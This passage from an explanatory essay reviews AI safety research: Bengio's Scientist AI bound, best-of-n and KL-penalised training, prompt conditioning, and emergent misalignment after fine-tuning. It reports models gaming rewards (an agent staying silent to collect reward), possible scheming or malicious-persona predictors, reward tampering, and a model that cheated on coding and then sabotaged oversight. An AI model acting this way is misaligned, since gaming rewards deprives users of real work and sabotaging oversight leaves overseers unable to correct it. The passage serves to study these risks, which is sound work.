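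Bengio and colleagues also address a related worry, that the predictor might systematically misunderstand the statements it evaluates. They accept that a misunderstanding that happened to favour $H$ would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare, because it would generally conflict with the requirement that answers stay consistent across paraphrases, implications and contradictions, and because training never rewards a misunderstanding for helping $H$. Consistency checks would catch a predictor that approves a reply in one wording and rejects it in another. They are less useful against a predictor that has dropped a hypothesis everywhere, because its answers would still agree with one another. The error would show only on questions where the missing hypothesis matters.

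The designers' best protection is probably their requirement that questions about harm make up at least a fixed share of training. A false belief that affected all of those questions would raise the loss noticeably. To detect narrower false beliefs this way, the designers would have to know which harms to ask about and give each one enough weight. The common-cause objection doesn't prove that dangerous predictors are common, but answering it requires estimating how often a single cause produces many harmful errors, and counting the errors doesn't help with that.

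### Limits that the paper acknowledges

The theorem compares trained predictors with untrained ones that have the same loss, but untrained predictors almost never have a low loss. A predictor that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a chance below $10^{-159}$ of getting at least 900 right. Nobody could find low-loss predictors by sampling random networks, let alone measure what share of them is dangerous. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a region that had zero probability at the start. This holds if every setting of the network's parameters has a nonzero starting probability, but some common methods draw the starting values from a limited range that training can leave.

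Bengio and colleagues say that testing trained predictors can refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but can't establish it. If 1,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. They also say that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice. Even deciding whether a given predictor is dangerous requires computing $P_n$, which is generally intractable.

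The bound also doesn't cover hazards that the posterior misses. If the data don't show that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may rate a recipe that uses it as acceptable. A predictor that matches this rating isn't dangerous by the paper's definition, even if the recipe harms people who follow it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem.

They also exclude "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute". The predictor that dropped the hypothesis about reassurance falls between their categories, because nothing in it aims at harm but the effects of its mistake are as coordinated as those of a deliberate plan. It is dangerous under the formal definition, which depends only on the resulting risk. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare was designed for harms that require many separate failures, and it is much weaker here.

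The malign hypotheses from the previous section raise a further problem for the posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can model malicious agents without being one, and that if it gave weight to such agents, its predictions would include the harms they cause and the guardrail would become more cautious. This reply works for agents who are part of the world being described, but less well for a hypothesis in which the agents produce the predictions. If such a hypothesis had 99% of the weight and always put the risk at zero, a recipe with a true risk of 30% would get an estimate of 0.3%. The definition of "dangerous" uses the same posterior, so applying it wouldn't reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a neutral prior, but the theorem gives no method for obtaining one.

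### Criticism, replies and experiments

Published criticism has mostly addressed the 2025 proposal and an earlier theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a truthful answer can be dangerous. For example, if asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an AI agent. LawZero addresses this with a guardrail that evaluates what would happen if people saw the reply, but the guardrail works only as well as the predictor's estimate of harm.

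The same post argues that a system can't learn causes from data alone. Observing that two things occur together doesn't show which causes the other, and scientists settle such questions by experiment. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system limited to causal claims people have already written down would be an index of knowledge rather than a scientist. Bengio and colleagues allow experiments, but people or a separate, audited program must carry them out and record the results as new data. They concede that training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

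The post also warns that training on human writing produces a model that can play malicious characters. Relabelling text as claims by particular people is supposed to prevent this. The key premise is that the predictor will learn the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X" in every domain. Bengio and colleagues say that others must test this premise for any actual system.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses an earlier bound on harm that Bengio and others published in 2025, and identifies realizability, the assumption that the true explanation is among the candidates, as a main open problem. The 2026 paper still assumes realizability when arguing that the predictor will be accurate. The justification is that language and computer code can express every known scientific model. The proof of Theorem 5.26 doesn't need the assumption. The critique also observes that no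 theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around the predictor. Bengio agrees that people could misuse the design. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

In the same interview, Bengio described the coming result as a guarantee that an AI would have only a "vanishingly small probability" of doing something bad of its own accord if its training met certain conditions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, also mentions conditions. *The Case for Scientist AI* states without qualification that this training "does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem gives a conditional bound on a probability, and neither term in the bound has an established value.

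Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. The paper suggests training an existing language model on relabelled text to see whether it becomes more honest and accurate. This would take much less compute than training a predictor from scratch, but it wouldn't test the bound directly, because the proposed design doesn't start from a language model. $R_{\text{shell}}$ depends on the starting distribution, and a model trained on human text already has many behaviours that vary together.

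A much smaller experiment could test the common-cause objection. Researchers could train many small networks to approximate a posterior that can be calculated exactly, select those with nearly equal loss, and measure how often they underestimate the same group of risks together. If the errors were close to independent, large coordinated failures should almost disappear as the group of risks grows. If the errors had a common cause, the failure rate would level off at a value that gives a first estimate of the number the theorem requires.

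## What happens when an imperfect predictor is searched, steered or fine-tuned

People often draw many answers from a language model and keep the best, train the model towards a higher score, write prompts about situations that never occurred, or fine-tune it on a small set of examples. Each of these uses can turn an error that is very rare in single samples into a common one.

### Keeping the best of many samples

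Suppose the source never writes a certain harmful answer, but a model gives it a probability of $10^{-5}$. This adds about 0.00001 nats to the model's loss. A developer who draws $n$ answers will get the harmful one at least once with probability $1-(1-10^{-5})^n$, which is 1% for 1,000 answers and 63% for 100,000. With a perfect predictor, this probability is zero for any $n$.

The harmful answer does the most damage if the developer's scoring method gives it a high score. In *best-of-n* sampling, the developer draws $n$ answers to one prompt and keeps the one that a *reward model*, usually a network that estimates how good an answer is, scores highest. Suppose the model's other answers are right half the time. The reward model gives right answers 1 point and wrong ones 0, but it mistakenly gives the harmful answer 2.

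| Answers drawn | Chance that the developer keeps a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 37% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse in this way once $n$ is large enough. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they also saw accuracy rise and then fall. They measure a reward model's error as an average over the base model's answers, which hides rare mistakes just as average log loss does. In the example, the harmful answer adds only 0.00004 to the mean squared error. They also designed a more cautious way of choosing among the samples, which stops favouring higher scores beyond a certain point, and proved that it doesn't get worse as $n$ grows.

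Best-of-n makes any kind of output at most $n$ times as likely, so a developer can multiply a limit on how often the model misbehaves by $n$ to get a limit that holds after selection. *Quantilization* relies on a similar limit. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution and picks one at random from, say, the top 0.1%, which makes any action at most 1,000 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. A trained imitator is an obvious candidate, but it may give small probabilities to actions that the people it imitates would never take, and the quantilizer can make those actions up to 1,000 times as likely.

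A model with many users produces so many samples that rare failures can appear even if nobody is searching for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from small tests. They measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even when it was far too low to show up in a single sample. They then extrapolated the highest of these probabilities, $p$, to larger sets of prompts, using a rule in which every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-5}$, the rule predicts about 0.0013 for the worst of a million.

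Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps improving a prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL budget

Developers also use reinforcement learning to raise a model's score, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence from the new model to the base model they started with. This is the reverse of the divergence that log loss controls. If it is kept finite, the new model can't produce any output to which the base model gives zero probability. If the base model were a perfect predictor, that would include every output the source never produces.

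A trained base model rarely gives any output a probability of zero. If it gives an output a probability of $10^{-6}$, a new model that always writes that output has a KL divergence from the base model of only $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ nats. The divergence is 6.2 nats if the new model writes it half the time, and 0.08 nats if it writes it 1% of the time. For comparison, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the divergence for best-of-n as at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

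*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be close to an imitator of people without being close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. If a new model is identical to the imitator, the divergence from the new model to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the new model to the people is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an action that people never take.

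Their main theorem concerns an idealised base model that predicts by Bayesian inference on a universal prior, after observing a history of trusted human actions. Let $U$ be the score that an agent is trained to maximise, and $E$ an event that has never happened before. For every program that might describe the people, there is a longer program that predicts the same behaviour until $E$ happens and then acts to get a nearly maximal score. The extra length in bits is

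$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $v$ is the target score, $\xi$ is the base model's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

As with the malign hypotheses, Bayes' rule can't lower the longer program's relative weight, here at least $2^{-\Delta}$, until the two programs' predictions differ. After $E$, the base model must assign at least that share of its probability to the high-scoring behaviour. An agent can therefore switch to this behaviour completely for a penalty roughly proportional to $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million and the penalty about 13.9 nats. The search code would probably need far more than 20 bits, but even at 1,000 bits the penalty would be only about 690 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token over a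 million tokens.

This penalty doesn't depend on how careful the people were, or directly on how much of their behaviour the base model has seen. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The danger depends on a separate assumption that an agent could get a nearly maximal score only by unsafe means, such as taking control of its own reward. The speed objection to malign hypotheses also applies here, since the longer program has to search through policies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the idealised base model is unrealistic, and they experimentally tested the parts of the argument that might apply to real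 models.

One experiment trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned more reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now long out of date, wrote those replies and was also the base model that the agent was penalized for diverging from. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total budget for divergence was 10 or 20 nats, about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

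With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

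Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent had moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an output with a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who stays silent after the student says "I didn't want to bother you." Nobody counted, though, and web text may contain plenty of broken transcripts with blank turns. The experiment shows that a small divergence budget can allow behaviour nobody wanted, but not how much Mixtral's errors as a predictor contributed. It does support their advice to track the total divergence over a conversation instead of the divergence per token, because the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose in longer conversations with the same total budget.

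Even a perfect base model can be fine-tuned on a faulty reward. Suppose the base model produces outputs that score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that the extreme scores are all mistakes by the reward model. A fine-tuned model can write outputs scoring above a million once in 10,000 times, which raises its average score by about 100 or more, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.0017 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors have such *heavy tails*, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and without becoming any more useful. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high quality.

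Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a search scored only about 2 points above the base model's average. Its log-probability under the base model was about −1,340, yet a policy could produce it 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only about 13 nats from the base model. The KL limit didn't rule this out, but the gain in score was too small to justify the divergence. They add that real reward errors are probably not independent of quality.

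To make the base model safer to use this way, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing it with the imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. As long as the true model is on its list, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. This restores the guarantee that a perfect base model would give, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that tying an agent to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

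Another remedy is to make the reward model deliberately pessimistic. In tests reported in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes the penalty as part of standard training on human feedback, but says that training on rewards a program can verify follows different best practices.

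With an ordinary base model, unlikely behaviour therefore uses more of a KL budget, but the budget doesn't forbid it. A developer can use the base model's probability of a particular bad output to calculate how much of the budget it would take, but has to think of that output first.

### Prompts about situations nobody has seen

A prompt can also make a rare error common without changing the model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work from a predictor by choosing what it predicts. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the model would have to predict the work done during that year. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models, provided the model predicts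 people and not dangerous AI systems.

A prompt is evidence about what sort of world would contain it. Suppose that, of all documents, one in a million is written by careful researchers and has a certain opening, and one in 100 million is written by a malicious AI system and has the same opening. A perfect predictor that sees the opening gives the malicious source a probability of about 1%. A network that overestimates the frequency of the malicious documents a hundredfold gives it 50%, although this error adds less than a millionth of a nat per document to its loss. Conditioning on a prompt divides by the prompt's probability, so a small error can be magnified more when the prompt is rarer.

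The most useful prompts in this scheme would be very rare or new. A report from 2040 can't appear in today's training data, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model continues it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could show "arbitrary behavior off-distribution". They therefore assume that it has learned a general model of the world and infers hidden facts from what it reads. They think this plausibly describes current language models, but expect a model to represent distant parts of the world less accurately, because those parts matter less for predicting text. They also say it is unclear whether a model trained on past text would generalise to future dates.

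Limited knowledge can also change what a model infers from a prompt. In one of their examples, a model is given the information that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but if its training data included the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there was an earthquake. A user who expected the less informed model to respond to this prompt like a perfect predictor would be wrong.

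Hubinger and colleagues argue that choosing the right thing to predict matters at any level of ability, since an AI trying to imitate a malicious superintelligence shouldn't be trusted even if it is no smarter than a person. This argument is a good reason to avoid some prompts, but it gives much less assurance about the rest, because an imperfect model may predict the wrong author even when the prompt is carefully written. The perfect predictor is most useful as a guide to a model's behavior on ordinary prompts, where the training data show what the right continuation looks like.

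### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning changes the network itself and can affect answers that have nothing to do with the new examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

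In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every bad-advice dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training and in a reasoning model rewarded for bad answers during reinforcement learning.

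Later experiments found high rates of misaligned answers in other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. These rates came from sampling eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects.

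Malicious examples may not cause all of this misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, and in 4.5% after training on a taste for scatological material. Another group had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Rates this low may therefore come from a general disruption caused by fine-tuning. That explanation is less convincing for rates of 27% to 40%, although the studies used different models, questions and judges.

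Narrow datasets also differ from ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of bad examples in a mixture. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it didn't become broadly misaligned.

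Low loss on the new examples doesn't show whether the damage has spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. But a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so some of the pattern was already present.

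### Characters learned in pre-training

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that connects these results to the perfect predictor. It proposes that a base model learns to predict many kinds of characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each new training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

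The made-up numbers below illustrate how quickly such evidence could add up. Each row after the first applies Bayes' rule to code with an unrequested security flaw.

| | Competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any examples | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| After one flawed program | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| After three flawed programs | 0% | 28% | 72% |

These figures assume that a competent author writes a flaw 0.1% of the time, a careless one 10% and a malicious one 50%. If the user asks for insecure code, all three authors might write it equally often, so the probabilities wouldn't change. This would explain why the educational examples had no effect. *Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea. Developers change the training prompts so that the unwanted behaviour becomes an acceptable response to a request.

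Even a base model that predicted perfectly could become malicious after fine-tuning, if malice were the best explanation of the new examples. Emergent misalignment therefore needn't come from a gap between the model's loss and the optimum.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that fine-tuning draws on characters from pre-training. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in models misaligned by fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

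But exact Bayesian updating doesn't fit all the results. With the numbers above, 6,000 flawed programs would make it nearly certain that the author was malicious. A competent author is only about twice as likely as a malicious one to write a secure program, so a few hundred secure programs couldn't reverse that conclusion unless the predictor also gave some probability to the author having changed. Yet Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 good examples. Marks and colleagues also consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions the base model on new evidence.

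One of their own tests supports this caution. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to predict the user's next word. It gave "heads", which led to the puzzle, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. Its base model, which had not been through the later training, gave each result about 50% in most versions of the test. A fair coin is no more likely to land on the side that the assistant would prefer, so the later training had changed more than the assistant's character.

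Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They also describe a possible *router*, a simple mechanism that selects whichever character earns the most reward. If developers trained for user engagement, the router could keep selecting engaging characters even if no character had engagement as its goal. This would resemble best-of-n sampling, except that the search would happen inside the network.

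A well-chosen character also doesn't remove the base model's errors. Marks and colleagues attribute strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to limits in the network that predicts the assistant, not to the assistant's character. An assistant with good intentions could therefore still give dangerous advice where the network's predictions are poor.

For fine-tuning, the perfect predictor still suggests a useful question about each training example: what sort of person would write this answer to this prompt? The results with insecure code show that the sort of person implied can matter more than the subject of the example. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like characters from pre-training, but they didn't notice their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.
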